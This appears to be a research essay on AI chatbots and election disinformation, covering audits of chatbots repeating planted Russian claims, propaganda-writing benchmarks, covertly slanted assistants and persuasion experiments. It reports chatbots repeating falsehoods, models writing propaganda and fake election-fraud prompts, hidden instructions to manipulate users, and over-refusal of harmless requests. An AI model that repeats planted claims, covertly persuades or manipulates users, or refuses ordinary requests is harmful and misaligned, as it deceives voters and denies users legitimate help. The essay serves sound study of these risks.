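Storm-1516 probably wasn't aiming at chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the group may just have benefited from them. The group had used nearly the same kind of video in 2024, when fewer people asked chatbots about elections, so its use of that method in 2026 is weak evidence that it had begun targeting them. Its intention matters for predicting whether operators will get better at making chatbots give false answers, though it makes no difference to a voter who received one.

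The wording of NewsGuard's question also limits what the case can show. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, because the video did accuse Talarico, but it would have given a voter a false impression. NewsGuard also mentioned the accusation in its question, and someone who asked only about Talarico's policies might never have seen it.

### What the audits asked

In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to chatbots and count the answers that repeat planted claims. NewsGuard has run such audits since 2024, when its first audit of ten chatbots found that 31.75% of answers repeated stories linked to Storm-1516, as Lawfare reports. Its best-known audit, in March 2025, found that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time, a result quoted in infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In a 2026 audit of Claude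 alone, the rate was 15%, according to Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot*.

Other researchers found much lower rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots about a month after NewsGuard published its Pravda audit. In 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity's Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of that test, explains its method in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

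| Audit | Questions and how the researchers chose them | Answers that repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims that the Pravda network had spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on details found only in Pravda stories | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question on each | 7% with no challenge at all; about 25% if mixed answers count |
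| NewsGuard, 2026 | Pro-Kremlin falsehoods, put to Claude only | 15% |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Recurring conspiracy theories about US elections, from testers who posed as sympathisers and kept pushing | 0% |

The Brennan Center's zero is impressive because chatbots tend to agree with people who press them. But the theories were old, such as rigged voting machines and ballots dumped after the polls close, and the chatbots could draw on years of debunking, which is the opposite of a data void. Norden expects new falsehoods to reuse the old themes, so that chatbots will keep rejecting them. That may be right for claims about voting machines, but is less likely for an invented accusation against one candidate.

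Chatbots that rejected every theory still made other mistakes. Half of the responses the Brennan Center collected contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. The chatbots were also poor at recognising AI-made images, including some that their own tools had produced, so they might have told a voter that a fake photograph was real.

The gap between 33% and 5% is more puzzling, because the two tests were only weeks apart. Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots each question four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding its full list, and counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

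The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. NewsGuard's five questions produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been 13%, still well below 33%. The rest of the gap must come from the way each team scored answers, the six or more chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, or the particular five questions. Thirteen questions are also a small sample, even if each is asked many times.

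A chatbot's failure rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a failure. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, the chatbots clearly debunked the claim in about three-quarters of 180 answers. The rest included mixed answers, such as one in which Meta AI attributed an invented story to the French magazine Le Point and expressed doubt in the sixth paragraph. Only 12 answers failed to challenge the claim at all, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In a Forum AI study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

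### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain most of the failures better than grooming does. In their test, 34 answers cited a Pravda website, and nearly all came from Copilot. All 34 were replies to narrow questions rather than to the three questions on widely debunked claims. Only four used the citation to support a falsehood, although about a third of the rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

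The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to every kind of question. This is a fair argument against the idea that 3.6 million articles have corrupted chatbots in general, but a weak one against deliberate targeting, because an operator who wanted to reach chatbots would choose topics that few other sources cover. The same 34 citations would appear whether Pravda's owners had aimed at chatbots or only at search engines and readers. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, for example by inventing an event that nobody else could have covered.

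Later work supports the idea that voids matter. Morgan Wack, who also led the study of DCWeekly, tested models on falsehoods with little credible coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that the models rejected 93% of claims that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had, so they failed to reject claims more than three times as often when there was no fact-check. Part of this difference might have existed without the fact-checks, because fact-checkers may choose claims that are more prominent or more obviously false.

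### Leading questions and real ones

A leading question assumes the false claim is true. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June 2026 and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six rejected the premise. Still, leading questions are generally a harder test than asking whether something happened, and asking for an article based on the false claim is harder still.

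Imagine a chatbot that repeats a planted claim in 2% of its replies to neutral questions, 10% of its replies to leading ones and 30% of its replies to writing requests. An audit with equal numbers of each would report the average, 14%. If 90% of real users asked neutral questions, 9% asked leading ones and 1% wanted an article, the rate for real users would be

0.9 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 3%

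Both figures can be correct. The audit figure is nearly five times as high because it measures how the chatbot responds when prompts push it to repeat planted claims.

Some leading questions are realistic. Somebody who believed the Talarico video might well have asked a chatbot why Talarico had not withdrawn from the race. But that person would already have seen the claim, so a bad answer would have confirmed a false belief instead of spreading it to someone new.

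Researchers could avoid much of this problem by keeping question types apart. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) does this with 15 ordinary questions and five adversarial ones for each US state it covers. Using questions that voters really ask would improve the tests further. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a study that put real voter questions to seven chatbots. On the practical details of voting, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled someone, for example about a deadline. These were ordinary errors that didn't require anyone to plant false claims.

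To measure how often users receive planted claims, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an analysis of user logs in which between 5% and 18% of questions were political, and most of those asked for plain facts. If one political question in 1,000 touched on a planted claim, and chatbots repeated the claim in a tenth of their answers to those questions, one political answer in 10,000 would contain it. Researchers would need between about 55,000 and 200,000 conversations to find 10,000 political questions, and might find only one case among them.

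A better sample would include extra conversations from the first two days after a new falsehood appears, when the data void is widest, and then weight them by how many people asked. It would keep users' own wording and languages, and the people scoring the answers wouldn't know which company made each chatbot. Few people outside the chatbot companies have logs of these conversations. Google told NPR that the audit's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is plausible, and Google could show how rare they were.

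Companies also change how their products respond to the specific questions that auditors send them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. A second audit that reused those queries would make Bing look safer than it is on new ones.

### What models will write on request

*InfoOps Bench*, published in July 2026, measures whether a model without web search will write propaganda for an operator, rather than whether it will mislead someone who asks a question. Quelle and colleagues drew their material from over 2,100 real information operations, which they found by monitoring media and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. They selected potentially harmful claims and left out those a fact-check had found to be true.

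Each of 17 models received every claim in four framings. The simplest was a request for a social media post, while the most elaborate gave the model a role, such as news influencer or advocacy campaigner. None of the framings mentioned disinformation or the claim's source. Another model judged whether each reply kept the claim's harmful content, and its judgments matched those of human judges 92.3% of the time.

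The models complied in 9.0% to 90.7% of cases. Anthropic's three models had the lowest rates, from 9.0% to 13.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied 44.5% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 63.8%, and Mistral's three models about 90%. The Mistral models often made a claim worse. One added a line about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. The direct request worked best overall, so an operator may not need an elaborate pretext.

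A low compliance rate can also reflect general caution. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate, also complied with only 70% of requests for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The most compliant models matter more to the overall threat than the average does, because operators can choose which model to use, and 11 of the 17 models complied more than half the time.

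These results support the claims of use and scale, but they don't show how many people would read the posts. Quelle and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the posts change beliefs.

### When the owner sets the slant

The company that runs a chatbot can slant its answers without planting anything on the web. It chooses the training data, writes standing instructions that users normally don't see, and can filter questions before they reach the model. It doesn't need a data void, and the slant can reach everyone who asks about the subject.

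The best-documented incident happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and then began publishing the instructions. The incident came to light quickly because the replies were public and obviously off topic. A slight slant in private conversations would have been much harder to notice.

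A chatbot's published instructions can help explain its behaviour. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud, most refused. Grok wrote them and added that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden guessed that Grok made this remark because its published instructions did not list election disinformation among forbidden activities. In later runs, Grok omitted the remark but still wrote the prompts.

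*InfoOps Bench* has more systematic evidence about China. Its control test used requests for posts based on 50 factually grounded statements critical of the Chinese government, such as the statement that the Chinese army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of these. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with 88% and 24%, and the company's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests. Another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, dropped only from 99% to 92%. A refusal keeps information from users, which is different from persuading them of something false.

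On whether hidden instructions can influence people, Quelle and colleagues cite an experiment by Canfer Akbulut and others (2026). Models told to manipulate people changed participants' beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health. Telling a model to manipulate people is cruder than giving it a slant, though, and participants in an experiment may pay closer attention than ordinary users do.

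A slant set by a chatbot's owner is easier to check for than a covert network of accounts, because anyone can ask the chatbot and its rivals the same questions and compare the answers. The detection probability *d* should therefore be fairly high for a large, lasting slant on a well-known topic, but low if the company changed the answers for only a few days or only for some users.

### How many people see a planted claim?

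Chatbots repeat planted claims in their answers, and the risk is greatest on obscure topics and in the first day or so of a new story. How many people see these answers is unknown. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that chatbots helped the Talarico claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but does not say how many people received the false answer.

A rough calculation makes that doubtful for the first day. If the 850,000 views came from 850,000 people, 1% of them asked a chatbot about the accusation, and a third of those got an answer that repeated it, then chatbots repeated it to about 2,800 people. Their answers would have had to be 300 times as persuasive as the video to have the same total effect. If 5% asked and half of those got such an answer, the number is about 21,000, and the answers would have had to be 40 times as persuasive. People who had never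 seen the video could add to either figure, but only if they asked something that brought up the claim.

The added effect also depends on where these people would otherwise have looked. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) left the falsehood unchallenged, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). The comparison is imperfect because a page of links and a written answer need different scoring rules, and because one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian. Still, someone who switched from searching to asking a chatbot may have become less likely to see only the false version. The AI summaries above search results, which people see without choosing to ask a chatbot, did worse than the links.

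Nobody has published how many users asked about a planted claim while chatbots were repeating it, what share got the false version, or how many believed it. Nobody has shown how long the answers stayed wrong in the Talarico case, either. AI companies could use their own logs to count how many users asked and what share got the false version, without naming any user. Finding out what people believed would take a survey or an experiment.

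## Scaling persuasion experiments up to a population

Controlled experiments measure how much people's opinions change, which the record of caught operations doesn't show. Researchers randomly assign people either to a conversation in which a chatbot argues for a position or to a control group that talks about something else. Because the assignment is random, any difference in opinion between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the conversation. Most of these experiments can't show how often people have such conversations when nobody pays them to.

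### Effects when researchers arrange the conversation

In a study by Hause Lin and others, published in Nature in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in all three countries studied, chatbots moved voters towards the candidate they liked less.

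The 3.9 points are an average movement along a scale, not a share of votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. According to Nature Asia, the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which a covert operator would hide.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* the same month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the models persuasive. The table lists each gain in persuasion next to the baseline effect reported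 for it.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points | Baseline effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model (estimate) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, for open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

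Personalisation added the least, although many people fear it most. A second model, which predicts how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind and sends the best one, raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o OpenAI released in August 2024. This gain is the most worrying for anyone trying to catch operators, because an operator could run a model of that size privately.

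More persuasive models also made more false claims. Across the study, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. More likely, a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of all the features, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

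Newer models have performed well compared with campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from 2025, on a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 11.8.

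These figures look far larger than Lin's 3.9 mainly because Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported a policy at all, so somebody who went from neutral to slightly in favour counted in full. Opinions about a minimum wage are probably also easier to change than opinions about Trump. The comparison with advertising favours the chatbots, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

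The newer results also weaken the case that facts are the key to persuasion. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the British study. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. An operator can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

We can judge the added effect of language models by comparing them with human writers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with unusually strong human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, British participants discussed a policy with either a chatbot or a human and didn't know which.

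| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots held to the debaters' speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| Chatbots without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They still lost, except when the chatbots were limited to replies of about 50 words and had to take a minute and a half over each. Without those limits, the chatbots wrote nearly 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

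Most publicly documented influence operations used models to write articles and short comments. A Facebook comment is too short for 37 claims, so the chatbots would lose much of their advantage there. They might keep some of it, because even the restricted chatbots had about twice the effect of ordinary online workers, and a troll farm is more likely to employ people like those workers than world-champion debaters.

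Evidence is mixed on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 50% more. This result is the better guide because the study was far larger. Even so, the message alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, and human propagandists could always write messages. DCWeekly's articles persuaded readers about equally well before and after the site switched to AI, which is consistent with AI-written text of that kind adding only a small effect.

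Chatbots can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either a chatbot or a professional canvasser ask them to give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the chatbot raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. But changing an attitude and prompting an action may require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action.

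### How much of the change lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies for their opinions, about ten months later for most of them. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the first donation, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new one.

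The two follow-ups together suggest that a conversation's effect on opinion fades quickly and then levels off. About a seventh of the effect was left after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left about a hundredth of 1%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and topics, but it implies that a persuader with one chance would do best to use it in the last days before a vote. An operation that wants to change what a country believes about a war or an ally would have to keep trying to persuade people.

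### The cost of a persuaded voter

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an earlier study by Chen, Kalla and other colleagues in the Journal of Experimental Political Science. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional campaigning. The chatbots, which used an older model, were no more persuasive than campaign advertising, and traditional methods could reach more people.

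At those prices, a campaign with $1 million could persuade 10,000 voters by traditional means, or about 13,300 to 20,800 with chatbots if it could find enough people willing to talk to them. Suppose it could find only enough people for the chatbots to persuade 2,000 voters. It would save $50,000 to $104,000 on those voters, and could persuade another 500 to 1,040 by spending the savings on advertising. Chatbots would then increase the total number of voters persuaded by 5% to 10%, rather than by 33% to 108%.

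The price of persuading a voter also depends on how well a conversation works outside the study. If it costs $5 to get somebody to talk to a chatbot and one person in ten changes sides, each persuaded voter costs $50. If only one in twenty-five changes sides in practice, the price rises to $125 and the chatbot becomes the expensive option. Covert operators may spend less on advertising than open campaigns, but they have to build accounts or outlets that people trust, and replace the ones that platforms remove.

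### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that tested persuasion in something close to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks to get used to it, some participants received a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

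Velez and colleagues measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7.

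The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked the topic because it fits everyday talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the slanted version had seen a mention. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service, but 40% still never saw a mention.

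The mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Among people who received the intended argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Some of the effect had probably faded by the final survey. Among people whose chats had included an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the estimate was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The persuasive passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

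The hidden instructions failed mostly because people were busy with other tasks. A weak model is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same service, a slanted version moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Participants whose earlier chats had suggested many openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose chats had suggested few, but their opinions moved no further. People who used the slanted version were slightly more likely to find the service biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that argued harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

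The trial is close to a direct test of what happens when an owner slants a chatbot through its instructions, but it is only indirect evidence about an outside group with fake accounts. Its results could overstate what an owner could do, because the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than normal use would, and because few Americans have firm views on basic income. The results could also understate it, because the researchers kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, as a determined company might.

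### From a trial to a population

To estimate what a trial result would mean for a whole electorate, one can multiply the effect by the share of it that survives each step outside the study:

shift = *E* × *x* × *a* × *p* − *C*

*E* is the effect in the trial, and *x* is the share of the population that has a persuasive conversation. The attention factor, *a*, is the share of the effect that remains when nobody gets people to concentrate on the argument. Persistence, *p*, is the share that lasts until it matters, for example until election day. Counter-persuasion, *C*, is how far opposing messages move opinion back.

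Take Lin's 3.9 points and suppose that 8% of the likely Trump voters have such a conversation. Their average preference then moves by 3.9 × 0.08, or about 0.3 point, before any other discount. The trial by Velez and colleagues suggests an attention factor of about 0.4, if one uses the people with recent openings so as not to count fading twice. If 40% of the effect then lasts a month, the result is

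3.9 × 0.08 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.05 point

Opposing messages that undid half of it would leave 0.025.

A shift of 0.05 point on the scale would change very few votes. In the trial on basic income, the open conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of about 12 points out of 100 and support by 21 percentage points. At that ratio, 0.05 point corresponds to fewer than one voter in a thousand. The true number is probably lower, because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about basic income.

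The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, with no counter-persuasion.

| Factor | Low, middle and high values | Shift at the low and high values, in points | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the trial, *E* | 1, 3.9 and 15.9 points | 0.013 and 0.20 | 16 |
| Share exposed, *x* | 0.1%, 8% and 50% | 0.0006 and 0.31 | 500 |
| Attention, *a* | 0.2, 0.4 and 1 | 0.025 and 0.12 | 5 |
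| Persistence, *p* | 0.14, 0.4 and 1 | 0.017 and 0.12 | 7 |

The low effect is roughly that of a campaign advertisement, and the high effect is the estimate for the most persuasive AI in the British study. The lowest exposed share represents a small covert operation, and the highest represents a slant in a chatbot that half the electorate uses.

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the result, so exposure matters most because it varies most. Ben Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* reaches the same conclusion about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A larger audience therefore helps an operator more than a better model does. The six Fish Food tweets fit this pattern.

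Unlike the other factors, counter-persuasion is subtracted from a campaign's effect. If two rival campaigns use equally good chatbots on equally large audiences, the net shift is close to zero, however persuasive the chatbots are. A covert operation may avoid this for a while, since opponents can't answer a message they haven't noticed.

With all four factors at their highest values, the shift is about 8 points, which would be a very large effect in most elections. Mass persuasion by a chatbot therefore can't be ruled out, but it would require a very large audience, long conversations that people choose to have, and good timing. With all four at their lowest values, the shift is about 0.00003 points. Multiplying extreme values exaggerates the range, but even a much narrower range would be consistent with both sides of the debate.

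### What real campaigns have achieved

We can check the calculation against field experiments on human campaigning. In a 2018 paper that Velez and colleagues cite, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 such experiments on contact with voters in the United States, including home visits, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. They also found effects when campaigns contacted people long before the election and the result was measured immediately, but these faded before election day.

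Canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points when researchers arranged the conversations, but their average effect in field experiments on general elections is near zero. That is a reason to expect chatbots, too, to persuade far less in an election than in a trial. But these field experiments can't rule out an effect as small as 0.05 points, because they are far too imprecise to detect one.

In a 2023 paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied a covert operation directly. They combined surveys of American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election with data on the posts that could have appeared in those users' feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Internet Research Agency's accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Unlike Bail's earlier study, theirs also covered people who might have seen the posts and scrolled past.

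About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. Many of the views therefore went to people who already agreed and had little room to move, so multiplying total views by an average effect gives an unreliable estimate. The study covered one platform, could measure only possible exposure, and would have missed a small effect. It is still one of the best guides to what a large covert operation achieved before language models, which is the starting point for estimating how much effect they add.

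### Whether chatbots can escape these limits

Much campaign contact interrupts people, whereas chatbot users start the conversation themselves and may keep talking. The British participants talked for several times as long as their payment required. Familiarity might also make chatbots more persuasive, since many users consult the same assistant every day about their health or work. David Rand, a senior author on both papers from December 2025, told Scientific American that the findings go against the common view that changing people's minds about politics is very hard.

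The effect on a population depends mainly on how often people want to have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. These small shares can add up for frequent users. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have 100 in the ten weeks before an election. At the average rates, about one such user in two would discuss the election once, and one in a hundred would ask how to vote. The broader category of politics, policy and social issues made up 5.75% of conversations, so the same person would have nearly six of those.

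An owner who slanted a popular chatbot would therefore have some opportunities to influence users' political views. But the users who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

Foreign operators with fake accounts are in a weaker position because they control none of these conversations. They have to start their own with strangers, on platforms that remove accounts, or plant claims where a chatbot will find them. The MEK-linked network in Anthropic's report instead impersonated an activist whom its targets already trusted. That method could keep much of the effect seen in trials, but only among the activist's contacts. An operator would need thousands of trusted identities to reach a national audience this way.

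*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale change will remain difficult. The evidence so far fits this prediction better than it fits the fear that language models will be irresistibly persuasive. The prediction could soon be out of date if many more people start asking chatbots political questions, because exposure is the factor that could grow the most.

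### How far the trials should move an estimate

A trial with arranged conversations shows that a model can change opinions, but is weaker evidence that covert operators are using models to do so. A reader might start by giving a 20% chance to the claim that covert operations using language models are changing opinions on a large scale. Large effects in trials were perhaps 95% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false, because a model can be persuasive without anyone delivering its arguments to the public. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises the reader's estimate to about 25%.

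The field experiment lowers the estimate. Suppose its small effect had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false. The estimate then falls to 19%, almost back to its starting value. The two chances are close because the experiment tested a slanted assistant, not fake accounts. The same result is much stronger evidence against the separate claim that a company is shifting opinion on a large scale through hidden instructions to its chatbot. If the result was four times as likely with that claim false as with it true, a starting estimate of 10% falls to about 3%.

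The trials are stronger evidence for added effect, since chatbots beat every group of human persuaders in conversation. But their advantage shrinks in short messages, and operators who just post comments may gain only volume. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems reasonable. A reader who gave added effect a 50% chance, assuming there is any effect, would move to 60%. This reader's probability that there is both an effect and an added effect would rise from 10% (0.2 × 0.5) before the trials to about 11% (0.19 × 0.6) after them.

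## Looking for effects in elections

Mass persuasion is hard to detect in election results, even though millions of people act on their political opinions and officials count the votes. Nobody can know how the same people would have voted without a persuasion operation. Commentators usually compare the result with polls or forecasts instead, but these miss by several points even when nobody interferes.

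### What one result can show

Suppose errors in forecasts of a candidate's vote share follow a bell curve, with two-thirds of results falling within 3 points of the forecast. A result in that range looks normal. The table shows how often a result would still look normal if an operation had shifted the vote towards one candidate, and how a normal-looking result would change a 20% estimate that such a shift took place.

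| Shift from the operation | Chance of a normal-looking result | Likelihood ratio against no shift | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | | |
| 1 point | 66% | 0.96 | 19% |
| 3 points | 48% | 0.70 | 15% |
| 5 points | 25% | 0.36 | 8% |
| 10 points | 1% | 0.01 | 0.4% |

A normal-looking result is therefore strong evidence against a shift of 10 points and almost worthless against a shift of 1 point.

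It is just as hard to confirm a small shift. If an operation really moves the vote by *s* points and forecasts miss by *e* points, the average likelihood ratio from one result (the geometric mean, because ratios multiply) is

exp(*s*² / 2*e*²)

With *s* = 1 and *e* = 3, the ratio is about 1.06, which raises an estimate of 20% to 21%. If the same shift occurred in many races and the forecast errors were independent, a little over 40 races would give a ratio of 10. But pollsters tend to err in the same direction in any one year. If they share an error of about 2 points, even an unlimited number of races gives a ratio of only 1.13.

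If an operation changed opinions in July, the October polls would already include the change, and the election result would match them. So comparing polls with results can reveal only persuasion that came late or that the polls missed.

A typical polling miss of 3 points may also be too optimistic for a midterm election. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) explains that surveys capture candidate preferences fairly well but struggle to predict who will vote, especially in low-turnout contests. Cheap online polls have also let in fake respondents, some of them bots that use AI. If the typical miss is 5 points, the average ratio for a 1-point shift falls to 1.02.

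An effect too small to detect can still decide an election. If a candidate wins by half a point, a 1-point shift could have produced the victory, and comparing the result with the polls would not show it.

### What the reviews of 2024 found

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, published several studies of the elections of 2023 and 2024. In May 2024 its researchers reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, with no clear sign that the results differed from what polls had suggested. This is evidence against large shifts in those 19 elections, but a comparison with polls could not have revealed shifts of a percentage point or less. The institute later counted 16 AI-made fakes or falsehoods that went viral during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. After the US presidential election,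 it found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result, but noted that there was little data to test this. It did think such material had amplified other falsehoods and made political arguments more heated.

In December 2024, two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED, to see what AI had added. Half had no deceptive purpose. For each of the deceptive ones, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or an actor, as the makers of one video in the collection turned out to have done.

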